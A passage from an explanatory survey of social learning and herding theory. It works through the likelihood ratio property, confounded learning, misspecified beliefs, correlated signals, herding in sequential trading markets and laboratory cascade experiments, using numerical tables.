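These assumptions also make escapability and pairwise escapability equivalent. The theorem applies to crowds in which everyone sees all earlier actions.

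### Investors who can also sell

Chen illustrates the theorem with the speculative investors mentioned earlier, whose signals are normal with standard deviation 1. They now have a third option, selling a small amount.

| Payoff | Undervalued (state 1) | Fairly valued (state 2) | Overvalued (state 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a large amount | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a small amount | −2 | −2 | 2 |

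If the states are equally likely at first and investors can't sell, everyone buys forever, because no signal makes fair valuation more likely than not.

With the option to sell, the first investor buys after a signal below 3.01 and sells after a higher one. Overvaluation and undervaluation no longer lead to the same action, so a purchase is now evidence against overvaluation. After two purchases, the public probability of overvaluation is low enough that the third investor neither buys nor sells after a signal between 2.03 and 3.03. If the asset is fairly valued, such a signal has a probability of about one in three. Neither buying nor selling is the right action in state 2, and no signal could have led the first two investors to choose it.

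The third investor buys below 2.03, refrains up to 3.03, buys again up to 3.69, and sells above that, which isn't a cut-off rule. The preference between buying and not buying still flips twice as the state rises, so preferences aren't single-crossing and excludability still fails. But each state now has its own best action, so interval optimality holds, and normal signals distinguish every pair of states. By the theorem, the crowd learns from every prior, so adding an action has restored learning without any change in the signals.

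Changing the noise can undo this. Gumbel noise is skewed, with density exp(−ε − exp(−ε)) at an error of ε, so large positive errors are much more common than large negative ones. Its density is log-concave, so the signals still have the MLRP. The likelihood ratio of a state w + 1 to the state w below it is

exp[1 − (e − 1) exp(−(s − w))],

which rises from 0 at very low signals towards e, about 2.72, at very high ones. Low signals are therefore arbitrarily strong evidence for a lower state, but high signals are only weak evidence for a higher one.

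Suppose the public probabilities of the three states are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With Gumbel noise, even the highest signals change them only to about 0.44, 0.15 and 0.41, so every investor buys, even if the asset is fairly valued or overvalued. With normal noise and the same public probabilities, an investor sells after a signal above 3.76, which 22 percent of investors receive if the asset is overvalued. Because state 2 isn't distinguishable from state 1 under Gumbel noise, pairwise escapability fails for buying, and a wrong herd can start from every prior that gives all three states positive probability.

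### Testing the noise alone

For location-shift signals, one can tell whether the crowd learns or herds without looking at the payoffs. Chen shows that under the theorem's assumptions, and if no action is best in every state, pairwise escapability is equivalent to pairwise distinguishability. This extends Arieli and Mueller-Frank's result from matching payoffs to any payoffs with interval optimality, but only for location-shift signals with the MLRP.

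In general, pairwise distinguishability is more demanding than pairwise escapability, because it also covers pairs of states that call for the same action. But with location-shift signals and the MLRP, if one state can't be distinguished from a lower one, then no state can be distinguished from any lower one. Suppose a state can't be distinguished from another one δ below it, so that the noise density satisfies g(s − δ) ≤ C g(s) for some constant C and all s. Applying the inequality m times gives g(s − mδ) ≤ C^m g(s), so the likelihood ratio is also bounded for states any multiple of δ apart. The MLRP extends the bound to every distance in between, including distances smaller than δ. Pairwise escapability then fails too, because at least two states call for different actions.

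If the noise is log-concave, every two states are distinguishable exactly when −log g(s)/|s| goes to infinity in both directions, meaning that both tails thin out faster than any exponential. For standard normal noise this quantity grows like |s|/2. For standard Gumbel noise it goes to infinity on the low side but only to 1 on the high side. Chen's test is sharper than the tail condition of Kartik and colleagues from the previous section. For example, a density proportional to exp(−|s| log(1 + |s|)) has tails too heavy for that condition but passes Chen's test.

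### Dropping one assumption

Chen describes the MLRP and interval optimality as a minimal pair of conditions for making the prior irrelevant, because the prior can matter when only one of them holds. The original example lacks both. Swapping the labels of states 2 and 3 makes a1 best in states 1 and 2 and a2 best in state 3. Preferences are then single-crossing, so interval optimality holds, but the signals still lack the MLRP. Relabeling the states doesn't change how agents behave, so the outcome still depends on the prior.

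Chen keeps the MLRP and drops interval optimality by returning to the original payoffs and constructing signals with the strict property. For a positive signal s, the likelihood ratio of state 3 to state 2 is 1.5 + 0.45s and that of state 1 to state 2 is exp(−s)/10. Negative signals are the mirror image. The two ratios add up to at least 1.6, so state 2 isn't distinguishable from the other two together. If x and y are equal and below 5/8, a wrong herd can start, and the belief then approaches probabilities of 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. The crowd learns when starting from almost every other prior outside the stationary region. So the strict MLRP alone doesn't make the prior irrelevant.

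When there are finitely many actions, each state has one best action, and signals have the MLRP, a wrong herd is possible from some prior if interval optimality fails. In that case, some action is best in two states but not in a state between them, and no signal can distinguish the middle state from both outer ones. It remains an open question in general which priors lead to a wrong herd when pairwise escapability holds but escapability fails.

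Chen settles one such case, the investors with normal noise who can only buy or not buy. There a wrong herd can start from every prior that excludes no state. Suppose the public probabilities of undervaluation, fair valuation and overvaluation start at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If everyone buys, the public becomes certain that the asset is undervalued without ever entering a cascade. But another sequence of actions leads into one:

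| Actions so far | Undervalued | Fairly valued | Overvalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| One investor doesn't buy | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Five in a row don't buy | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| The sixth buys | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| The seventh buys | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

After the seventh investor, no signal can raise the probability of fair valuation above 0.48, so everyone buys from then on. An investor refrains from buying only after a signal that leaves the probabilities of undervaluation and overvaluation not too far apart. When several investors in a row refrain, these two probabilities therefore even out, and two purchases then bring the belief into the stationary region. In Chen's first example, no finite sequence of actions could bring the belief into that region.

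The same method works from every prior that lies outside the region and gives every state positive probability. This is hard to prove because each investor who refrains moves the belief further from the region, and the purchases that bring it back magnify any remaining imbalance between the outer states. Chen shows that a long enough run of refusals reduces the imbalance faster than the later purchases can restore it. The proof depends on detailed estimates of the tails of the normal distribution. For other location-shift signals with the MLRP, it is still unknown whether a wrong herd can start from every prior when interval optimality fails.

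## Why can observers fail to learn even when signals have the property?

In the models so far, agents have the same preferences, know how the others reason, see their actions, and receive signals that are independent given the state. With two states and normally distributed signals, the crowd then learns the true state. If any of these conditions changes, the crowd can fail to learn even though its signals still have the MLRP.

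### Two tastes that cancel out

Suppose a concert will be either loud (the high state) or quiet (the low state), and people decide one after another whether to buy a ticket. Signals are normal with variance 1 and have mean 1 if the concert is loud and 0 if it is quiet. Half the people like loud music and buy only if the odds on loud are at least e (about 2.72) to 1. The other half like quiet music and buy only if the odds on loud are at most 1 to e. Everyone sees who bought a ticket, but not which music each person likes.

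When the public odds are even, a person who likes loud music buys after a signal above 1.5, and a person who likes quiet music buys after a signal below −0.5.

| Probability of buying | Concert is loud | Concert is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Likes loud music | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Likes quiet music | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| Person picked at random | 0.188 | 0.188 |

A purchase is equally likely in both states, so the public odds stay even forever. Smith and Sørensen discovered this outcome, which is called confounded learning. Unlike in a cascade, everyone still acts on their own signal, and some people of each type buy while others do not.

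Each type's behaviour is still monotone, since both have single-crossing preferences and follow cut-off rules. But the types rank the two actions in opposite orders. Buying is the higher action for people who like loud music and the lower one for people who like quiet music. A purchase would be good evidence about the concert if observers knew the buyer's type. If both types ranked the actions the same way, each would buy more often in the high state, so purchases would be more frequent in that state for any mix of types.

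The cancellation can still occur when the two groups are unequal in size. If 60 percent of people like loud music, purchases become uninformative at public odds of 0.80 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. Adding a third action usually prevents the cancellation, because each of the three actions would need to have the same probability in every state at a single belief, which happens only with special combinations of payoffs and signals.

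### When the cancelling belief attracts the crowd

Confounded learning would matter little if it happened only when a crowd started at exactly even odds. Suppose the public odds that the concert is loud are 1 + d, where d is small. A purchase is then slightly more probable if the concert is loud. A purchase multiplies d by about 2.19, and a decision not to buy multiplies it by about 0.73.

Purchases have probability 0.188, so the average multiplier is 0.188 × 2.19 + 0.812 × 0.73 = 1, as the martingale property requires. But over many people the multipliers compound, and what matters is their geometric average,

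2.19^0.188 × 0.73^0.812 ≈ 0.89.

The gap between the public odds and even odds typically shrinks by about a tenth with each person. The geometric average of unequal positive numbers is always below their ordinary average, so a confounding belief attracts nearby beliefs whenever neither action can move the public belief to the other side of it.

In this example, no action ever takes the public odds across 1. Since signals are unbounded, the crowd must end up either at odds of 1 or sure of the truth. Suppose the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of loud. If the concert is loud, the odds against the truth start at 1/2 and end at 0 or 1, so the crowd learns the truth with probability 1/2. If the concert is quiet, the odds would have to cross 1 for the crowd to learn the truth, so it ends up undecided with probability 1. With the same signals, a crowd in which everyone liked loud music would learn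 the truth with probability 1.

### Tastes that help

Varied tastes can also help a crowd learn. In *Social learning with private and common values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006) give each person a payoff that depends on the action, the state and a private taste. They find that, under weak conditions, the sequence of choices always reveals the state as the number of people grows.

In the opening example, signals matched the state with probability 2/3, and a cascade began at public odds of 4 to 1. Suppose each agent also gets a private bonus or penalty from the high action, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. At odds of 4 to 1, an agent with a high signal chooses low only if the penalty exceeds 7/9, and an agent with a low signal only if it exceeds 1/3. The low action therefore has probability 0.12 in the high state and 0.19 in the low state, so it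 is still informative.

For any public belief short of certainty, some agents have tastes that leave them close enough to indifference for the signal to matter. So no such belief is stationary, and the crowd learns even from bounded signals. Unlike the concert-goers, these agents all find the high action more attractive in the high state than in the low one, though their tastes change how much evidence each needs.

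Learning of this kind can take a long time. Goeree and colleagues find that the public may be nearly sure of a wrong state for a long period and then shift suddenly to the right one.

### Misjudging how much others have seen

The concert-goers know how common each taste is. When agents are instead wrong about one another, the public belief is no longer a martingale, and the crowd can become certain of the wrong state, which cannot happen under correct Bayesian updating.

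*Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) studies a crowd in which only some agents see earlier actions, while the rest follow their own signals. Those who see the history are wrong about how many others see it too. They treat copied choices as new evidence if they underestimate that number, and dismiss new evidence as copying if they overestimate it. Bohren's 2013 working paper assumes the MLRP. The published version instead relabels the signals so that the MLRP holds, which is always possible with two states.

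Suppose half the agents see the history, and the other half rely on private signals and choose correctly with probability 2/3. If the informed half are sure the state is high, 83 percent of all agents choose high when it is high, and 67 percent do when it is low. The percentages an informed agent expects in each state depend on the share of agents they believe to be informed.

| Believed share who see the history | Expected share choosing high if the state is high | Expected share choosing high if the state is low |
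|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 50% (correct) | 83% | 67% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

When the state is low, 67 percent of agents choose high. An agent who thinks nobody else sees the history expects exactly that share in the high state, and so grows more confident that the state is high. An agent who knows how many others see the history recognises 67 percent as the share expected in the low state. An agent who thinks 90 percent see the history expects nearly everyone to choose high in either state. When the state is high, only 83 percent do, which is closer to this agent's prediction for the low state, so the agent grows less confident that the state is high.

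Bohren proves that there are two thresholds, one on each side of the true share. In this example they are 0.32 and 0.66. Agents whose estimate lies between the thresholds learn the state with probability 1. Below 0.32, they may become certain of either the right or the wrong state. Above 0.66, their beliefs fluctuate forever.

These results affect when to publish evidence. If parents wrongly treat each refusal to vaccinate as an independent judgement, a late information campaign may not reverse a herd against vaccination, so Bohren recommends releasing information immediately and often. The timing would not matter in the long run if parents were fully rational.

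### Agreeing on the order but not on the strength

*Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) allows agents to misread signals, other people's tastes, or other people's reasoning, and allows several of these errors in the same crowd. It assumes that signals and preferences are "aligned", meaning that everyone who learns from signals agrees on which of two signals is stronger evidence for the high state, though they may disagree about how strong it is, and that all types rank the actions in the same order, which excludes the concert-goers. It also assumes that some agents follow only their own signals and that the others know such agents exist.

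The lowest action is then always more probable in the low state and the highest action in the high state. Beliefs cannot settle short of certainty, which rules out both confounded learning and the usual wrong herd. Bohren and Hauser show that the remaining possibilities depend on which state's predicted action frequencies are closer to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probabilities.

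One of their examples is partisan bias. A signal that should give the high state probability s, starting from even odds, seems to give it probability s^ν, where ν is below 1. Suppose that s has density 2s in the high state and 2 − 2s in the low state, that half the agents follow only their own signals, and that everyone has the bias but thinks others are free of it. If the state is low, their criterion gives these outcomes:

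| Bias ν | How a neutral signal (s = 0.5) reads | Long-run belief when the state is low |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.60 | below 0.66 | certain of the low state |
| between 0.53 and 0.60 | 0.66 to 0.69 | never settles |
| below 0.53 | above 0.69 | certain of the high state |

Observers can rank every pair of signals correctly, so that the MLRP holds in their models as well as in reality, but be wrong about the size of the likelihood ratios. When a crowd contains types with different errors of this kind, two groups that have watched the same history can become certain of opposite states. But if everyone's model is close enough to correct, the crowd still learns the truth with probability 1.

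### Small errors about tastes

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) consider a population whose members receive private signals at the start and then observe randomly chosen people's actions over time. People's actions depend on their beliefs and on tastes such as their attitude to risk. If people know how tastes vary in the population, they learn the state. But any error about how tastes vary, however small, can make learning break down completely.

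A simplified example shows why. Suppose a product's quality can be any number from 0 to 1, and people adopt it if its quality exceeds their personal threshold, so everyone's wish to adopt rises with quality. The thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if everyone believes the quality is 0.60, 60 percent adopt. But people slightly overestimate how keen others are, and expect a quality of 0.60 to produce 61 percent adoption. When they see 60 percent, they conclude that the quality must be 0.59. Then 59 percent adopt, so they infer a quality of 0.58, and their estimate keeps falling until it reaches 0, whatever the true quality is.

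When there are only two states, a small error cannot close the gap between the frequencies they predict. Neighbouring states on a continuum predict almost the same frequencies, so a small error lowers the estimate a little, which changes the behaviour from which people draw their next estimate. Bohren and Hauser say small errors may matter in settings with infinitely many states and private actions, and in settings where no action is always informative. Agents in the simplified version never receive new private evidence, so nothing corrects the drift.

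### Underrating other people's evidence

Some mistaken beliefs about other people improve the outcome for the group. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, agents read their own signals correctly but underestimate how informative other people's signals are. Signals are unbounded, and a tail exponent α governs how rare very strong signals are. Condescending agents think the exponent for others is α̃, which is higher than α.

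Suppose everyone so far has chosen high, and let x be the public's odds on the low state. Each further high action lowers x by a fraction proportional to x^α̃, because that is how likely the public thought a low action was. After n people, x is roughly n^(−1/α̃). The true probability that the next person breaks the run is proportional to x^α if the state is low and to x^(α + 1) if it is high, so it shrinks like n^(−α/α̃) or n^(−(α + 1)/α̃). The run is sure to break if these probabilities have an infinite sum over n, which requires α ≤ α̃ in the low state and α + 1 ≤ α̃ in the high state.

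| α̃ − α | A wrong run | A right run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | may last for ever | may last for ever | wrong herds are possible |
| between 0 and 1 | is sure to break | may last for ever | efficient learning |
| 1 or more | is sure to break | is sure to break | both actions continue for ever |

For example, the signals with densities 2s and 2 − 2s have α = 1, so correct agents learn from them inefficiently. If agents believe α̃ = 1.5, the chance of breaking a run of wrong choices shrinks only like n^(−2/3), and the expected number of wrong choices becomes finite. Each condescending agent does slightly worse than a correct agent would in the same position, because they give too little weight to earlier actions. But their actions reveal more of their private evidence, which helps everyone after them.

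### Seeing results instead of choices

A farmer may see a neighbour's harvest but not how the neighbour planted it. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study agents who see only whether each earlier agent had outcome 1 or outcome 0. The probability of outcome 1 depends on both the action and the state, and someone who knew the action could always learn something about the state from the outcome. Cascades are therefore harmless in this setting, because once everyone is sure to take the same action, their outcomes reveal the state.

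Learning can stop only while actions are uncertain. Suppose a disease may be more or less infectious, and vaccination is worthwhile only if the disease is highly infectious. The model ignores the protection that vaccinating one child gives to others.

| Probability of falling ill | Highly infectious | Less infectious |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Not vaccinated | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Parents with good private information vaccinate more often when the disease is highly infectious. If the vaccination rate is higher by 1/7 in that state, the extra vaccinations prevent exactly as many illnesses as the greater infectiousness causes, so the illness rate is the same in both states. Danenberg and Wolitzky call this oppositional confounding. In their example, private beliefs (starting from even odds) spread over an interval centred on 1/2. The cancellation can happen only if that interval covers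 at least 0.36 to 0.64, because with weaker private signals the vaccination rates never differ enough.

Match confounding occurs when the outcome gives evidence of whether the agent chose the right action. Suppose the right action succeeds with probability 3/4 and the wrong one with probability 1/4. When the public considers both states equally likely, agents are equally likely to be right in either state, so successes are equally common in both and the public learns nothing. A belief at which learning stops in this way always exists, but public belief converges to it only if private signals are precise enough.

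| Range of private beliefs | After a success | After a failure | Typical change in the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | × 3.38 | × −1.63 | × 2.4 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | × 1.89 | × −0.14 | × 0.61 |

With weak signals, almost everyone follows public belief even when it leans only slightly to one side, so a failure is strong evidence that it leans the wrong way. Public belief then moves to the other side of even odds and ends up further from them than before. With stronger signals, agents' choices are harder to predict, so outcomes are less informative, and public belief settles where they provide no information. This change happens when private beliefs range from about 0.30 to 0.70. As the range widens past that point, the worst long-run probability of a right choice drops from 1 to about 0.60. It recovers only to 0.75 when private beliefs cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

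The same happens with location-shift signals whose noise is normal. Under either kind of confounding, learning succeeds from all but a negligible set of priors if the noise is large enough, and fails from a range of priors if it is small enough. When agents see actions, these signals guarantee learning at every level of noise. Danenberg and Wolitzky point out that having more than two possible outcomes usually removes the problem, because all their probabilities would have to match at one belief. They contrast their result with a 2018 model by Wolitzky in which large groups act at the same time, people see unordered samples of outcomes, and precise private signals help the crowd learn.

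### Signals that repeat

Investors who read the same newsletter receive correlated signals. In *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, Awaya and Krishna (2026) add this correlation to the model with two states, two signals and two actions. Each agent's signal repeats the previous agent's signal with probability p and is otherwise a fresh draw. They prove that a herd always forms and that it sometimes chooses the wrong action.

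A signal that differs from the previous one must be a fresh draw, so it has its full likelihood ratio. A signal that matches the previous one may be a repeat, so it is weaker evidence. If fresh signals are right with probability 2/3 and each signal repeats the previous one with probability p, a high signal after another high signal multiplies the odds on the high state by (2 + p)/(1 + 2p). This ratio is 2 if signals are independent and 1.25 if half of them are repeats. It stays above 1 unless every signal is a repeat, so high signals are still evidence for the high state.

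Awaya and Krishna find that more repetition does not always make a wrong herd more likely. As p increases, the probability of a wrong herd alternates between rising smoothly and dropping suddenly, infinitely many times. If every signal repeated the first, the crowd would be wrong with probability 1/3.

| Probability that a signal is a repeat | High actions in a row needed to start a herd after a low first action | Probability of a wrong herd |
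|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.283 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.285 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.269 |
| 0.34 | 3 | 0.304 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.299 |

Between 0.02 and 0.03, the second high action becomes just too weak to outweigh a low signal. The next agent therefore follows their own signal instead of joining a herd, and later agents can learn from that choice, so in this case a little repetition is better for learning than none.

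More similar signals can therefore produce less similar actions, because people rely on their own signals for longer before a herd begins. Awaya and Krishna also show that some degree of correlation between signals can explain any finite sequence of actions. If ten people choose low and the eleventh chooses high, an observer who assumes independent signals would think the eleventh was irrational. With enough correlation, the first ten choices are too little evidence to outweigh a high signal, so choosing high is rational.

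## Does the property prevent herding when prices respond to each trade?

In the models so far, the cost of an action does not depend on how many people have already taken it, but share prices rise as people buy. Suppose an asset is worth 100 in the high state and 0 in the low state, and the agents of the opening example buy or sell it at a fixed price of 50. After two purchases, the public odds on the high value are 4 to 1. An agent with a low signal then values the asset at 67 and buys. If the price had risen to 80, the asset's expected value at the public odds, the same agent would sell.

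### How a market maker sets prices

Economists study this question with sequential trading models based on one that Glosten and Milgrom published in 1985. Traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy one unit, sell one unit or stay out. Some are informed and have a private signal. The others, called noise traders, buy, sell or stay out with equal probability, for reasons such as needing cash.

A market maker quotes an ask, the price at which traders can buy, and a lower bid, the price at which they can sell. Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit at zero, so the ask equals the asset's expected value given the past trades and a purchase by the next trader. The bid is the expected value given the past trades and a sale. The market maker's gains from noise traders thus cover its losses to informed traders. An informed trader buys if their estimate of the asset's value is above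 the ask, sells if it is below the bid, and otherwise does not trade.

Suppose 40 percent of traders are informed and their signals match the state with probability 2/3. A purchase is then 1.4 times as likely in the high state as in the low state.

| Earlier trades | Estimate after a low signal | Bid | Ask | Estimate after a high signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 42 | 58 | 67 |
| Four purchases | 66 | 73 | 84 | 88 |

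After four purchases, a trader with a low signal values the asset at 66, well above the starting price, but still sells because the bid is 73. Such a trader sells after any history of trades because, when the asset has two possible values, a trader's estimate exceeds the public's exactly when the signal is more probable at the high value. Purchases and sales therefore remain informative, and the price converges to the true value.

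### What Avery and Zemsky added

Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that price adjustments prevent herding when traders have private information only about the effect of a shock to the asset's value. "Herding" has a narrower meaning here than in earlier sections. A trader herds if they would have sold at the start but buy after the price has risen, or would have bought at the start but sell after it has fallen. Other informed traders may be doing the opposite at the same time.

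Herding returns when the market maker is also unsure whether a shock has occurred. In Avery and Zemsky's example, the asset is worth 50 if there is no shock, and 0 or 100 if there is one. Informed traders know whether a shock has occurred, and if it has, they receive a signal about its direction that is right with probability above 1/2.

Suppose signals have a precision of 0.6 and a fifth of traders are informed. Suppose also that after a quiet period and then several purchases, the public probabilities that the asset is worth 0, 50 and 100 are 0.055, 0.85 and 0.095. The public expectation is 52, because the market maker still thinks that probably nothing has happened. A trader with a bad signal knows that a shock has occurred, and the purchases are evidence of its direction that outweighs the signal. The trader values the asset at 53.5 and buys at the ask of 53.1. That purchase raises the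 next ask to 54.7, which ends the herding.

Prices hardly move during herding in this example. To get larger movements, Avery and Zemsky added uncertainty about how many traders had good information. Many economists concluded that herding in a market with efficient prices needed special, non-monotone signals. The signals in the example do lack the MLRP, however they are ordered, because the news that nothing has happened favours the middle value over both of the others. The patient's report about the drug dose lacks the property for the same reason.

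### Extreme values and middle values

Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that what matters is how each signal's probability varies across the values. Let the asset be worth 0, 50 or 100, with the two extremes equally likely at first. Write q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the public probabilities of the three values, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of a given signal at each. The trader's estimate minus the public expectation has the same sign as

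q₁q₂(p₂ − p₁) + q₂q₃(p₃ − p₂) + 2q₁q₃(p₃ − p₁).

Each term compares two values, and the last counts double because its values are twice as far apart. If p rises with the value, no term is negative, so the trader never sells, and if p falls, the trader never buys. A trader can switch sides only if the signal is U-shaped (more likely at both extremes than in the middle) or hill-shaped (more likely in the middle than at either extreme).

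When purchases have almost ruled out the value 0, only the second term matters. It is positive for a U-shaped signal, so a trader with that signal has a higher estimate than the public. When sales have almost ruled out 100, only the first term matters, and the same trader's estimate is below the public's. This trader therefore follows the trend, while a trader with a hill-shaped signal trades against it.

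| Signal | Choice at the start | Possible later switch |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, likelier at 0 than at 100 | sell | buy after the price has risen |
| U-shaped, likelier at 100 than at 0 | buy | sell after the price has fallen |
| Hill-shaped, likelier at 0 than at 100 | sell | buy after the price has fallen |
| Hill-shaped, likelier at 100 than at 0 | buy | sell after the price has risen |

The first two rows are herding, and the last two are what Park and Sabourian call contrarian behaviour. They prove that herding requires a U-shaped signal and contrarian trading requires a hill-shaped one. They also prove that if some signal has one of these shapes and is not equally likely at the two extremes, some trader will switch in the corresponding way after some history, provided there are enough noise traders.

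They illustrate the shapes with a financial firm whose competitor has just failed. The firm may collapse too, carry on unaffected, or thrive by taking over the competitor's customers. Evidence that the failure will affect the firm one way or the other is U-shaped, and evidence that it won't is hill-shaped.

In Avery and Zemsky's model, traders with news of a shock herd because their signals are U-shaped. The trouble with blaming non-monotone signals is that Avery and Zemsky's definition of "monotone" excludes herding almost by assumption. It requires each trader's estimate to stay between the public expectation and some fixed number after every trading history. A trader who sells at the start has an estimate below the public expectation, so the fixed number must be lower still. When the price rises, the trader's estimate must stay below the price, so the trader cannot buy. The definition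 neither implies the MLRP nor follows from it.

### Where the MLRP comes in

Suppose the three signals have the strict MLRP. Milgrom showed that a higher signal is then better news whatever the prior. All traders have seen the same past trades, so they share one prior, the public belief, before they see their signals. After every history, a trader with a higher signal therefore has a higher estimate of the asset's value, as Park and Sabourian prove in the supplement to their paper.

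When the property holds, the trader with the lowest signal always sells. If this trader didn't, no informed trader would, so a sale would carry no information and the bid would equal the public expectation. But this trader's estimate is below the public expectation, so they would want to sell. Similarly, the trader with the highest signal always buys. Neither can herd, and because both keep trading on their information, learning never stops. A purchase is always more likely when the value is higher, so a long enough run of purchases makes the lowest value arbitrarily unlikely relative to the other two.

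The MLRP does not rule out herding. It only orders traders' expectations relative to one another, whereas herding depends on how a trader's expectation compares with the price. The middle trader's expectation can be below the public expectation at one time and above it at another while staying between the expectations of the traders on either side.

### A middle trader who herds

The following signals have the strict MLRP.

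| Signal | Value 0 | Value 50 | Value 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The three signals are 0.6, 0.75 and 4 times as likely at 50 as at 0, and 0.17, 1.17 and 1.5 times as likely at 100 as at 50. Both ratios rise from each signal to the next, so the MLRP holds. But the middle signal is U-shaped, and it is slightly more likely at 0 than at 100. By Park and Sabourian's theorem for the MLRP, a trader with this signal sells at the start and buys after enough purchases if and only if the share of informed traders is below some limit.

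If the three values are equally likely at first, their formulas put the limit at 5/48, or about 10.4 percent. The middle trader's initial estimate is 47.6. With a share μ of informed traders, the opening bid is

50 × (1 + 0.4μ) / (1 + 0.9μ),

which falls as μ rises, because the market maker has more to fear from a seller. The bid is above 47.6 only if μ is below 5/48. When μ is between 5/48 and 5/17 (about 29 percent), the middle trader stays out at the start and buys after enough purchases. Park and Sabourian don't count this as herding, since the trader never wanted to sell. Above 5/17, the middle trader never buys.

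With 10 percent informed, an unbroken run of purchases has this effect:

| Purchases in a row | Bid | Ask | Middle trader's estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 52.5 | 47.6 | sell |
| 1 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 50.3 | stay out |
| 10 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 71.4 | stay out |
| 32 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 93.3 | buy |

The middle trader switches to buying after 22 purchases in a row, when the public expectation has reached 86. A run like that would be rare when nine traders in ten act at random, but a longer history has the same effect if purchases outnumber sales by enough. The middle trader herds because the purchases have made a value of 0 very unlikely, and the signal is stronger evidence for 100 than for 50. If the asset is worth 0, the trader is buying at a price far above its value, but the traders with low signals keep selling and the price eventually comes down.

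Under the MLRP, some limit on the share of informed traders is unavoidable. If nearly everyone were informed, the ask would lie between the middle and highest traders' estimates, and the bid between the lowest and middle traders' estimates, so the middle trader would never trade. Park and Sabourian report that no limit is needed in a 2008 extension by Romano and Sabourian, in which traders can choose any quantity and each quantity comes from one type of trader.

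### How long the herding lasts

Further purchases never end this kind of herding under the MLRP, because each one lowers the odds on the value 0 against both of the others and so strengthens the middle trader's reason to buy. In the example, a single sale right after the 22nd purchase would end the herding, but after ten more purchases it takes ten sales. In Avery and Zemsky's example without uncertainty about the quality of information, purchases during herding leave the odds between 0 and 100 unchanged and raise the odds on 0 against 50, which weakens the herding. Herding under the MLRP is therefore more durable than in their example, which seemed to need non-monotone signals. The price can rise almost to 100 during herding, and if the middle value is likely enough at the outset, herding can begin with the price near 50.

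The MLRP does not rule out contrarian trading. Signals with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.1), (0.35, 0.45, 0.3) and (0.15, 0.3, 0.6) also have the MLRP, but the middle one is hill-shaped. If there are enough noise traders, a trader with that signal sells at first and buys after the price has fallen. These purchases push the price back up until traders with that signal no longer have a reason to buy.

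Both kinds of switch make prices more sensitive to trades than they would be if each informed trader always made the choice they would have made at the start. When the middle trader begins to herd in the example above, the gap between bid and ask is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if the market maker knew that this trader always sold. The difference is small here because so few traders are informed. Park and Sabourian find that contrarian traders don't steady the market in this respect, though they are often said to.

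The results carry over to more than three possible values. Under the MLRP, herding can occur if a signal is more likely at each low value than at the high value equally far from the middle, and more likely at the highest value than at the second highest, again provided there are enough noise traders and the starting probabilities are symmetric. A trader whose signal becomes steadily more or steadily less likely as the value rises never switches sides.

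### Other routes to herding in markets

Herding can also come from motives that these models leave out. Park and Sabourian cite a 2008 model by Cipriani and Guarino in which traders get private benefits from trading. As private and public estimates converge, those benefits outweigh what a trader can earn from information, and a cascade begins. In another model from that year, by Dasgupta and Prat, traders' concern for their reputation has the same effect. The MLRP doesn't help here, because signals no longer affect trades.

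*Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2012) measures herding in 1995 trading data for Ashland Inc., a company on the New York Stock Exchange. As in Avery and Zemsky's example, the market maker in the model is unsure whether anything has happened. Cipriani and Guarino estimate that on days with news, an average of 2 percent of informed traders herd by buying and 4 percent by selling, with much more herding on some days than on others. Their model cannot produce contrarian trading, so the estimates don't show how common that is. In the laboratory, Park and Sgroi (2009), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that the traders who in theory should herd or trade against the crowd were a significant source of both behaviors.

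## Do people in experiments learn from others as the theory says?

The models assume that people follow cut-off rules and use Bayes' rule to adjust their cut-offs when they see earlier actions, giving each action the right weight. Experimenters can test these assumptions because they choose the signals and know what everyone saw. Participants nearly always respond to a signal in the right direction, but in most experiments they give other people's actions too little weight.

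### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested essentially the opening example of two equal actions in a row. Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenter was using. Two thirds of the balls were of one kind in the first urn and of the other kind in the second. Each person saw one ball privately, announced a guess in turn, and earned money if the guess was right. Cascades formed in most cases where the early signals were unbalanced enough to make them rational. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also found many cascades when participants earned money for agreeing with the others.

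These results don't test the MLRP, because it always holds with two states and two signals. Here a subject can break a cut-off rule only by guessing against their own ball when they have no other information. The design also can't distinguish Bayes' rule from simple counting, because with equally reliable signals, someone who joins the majority whenever it leads by two makes the same guesses as someone who calculates the odds.

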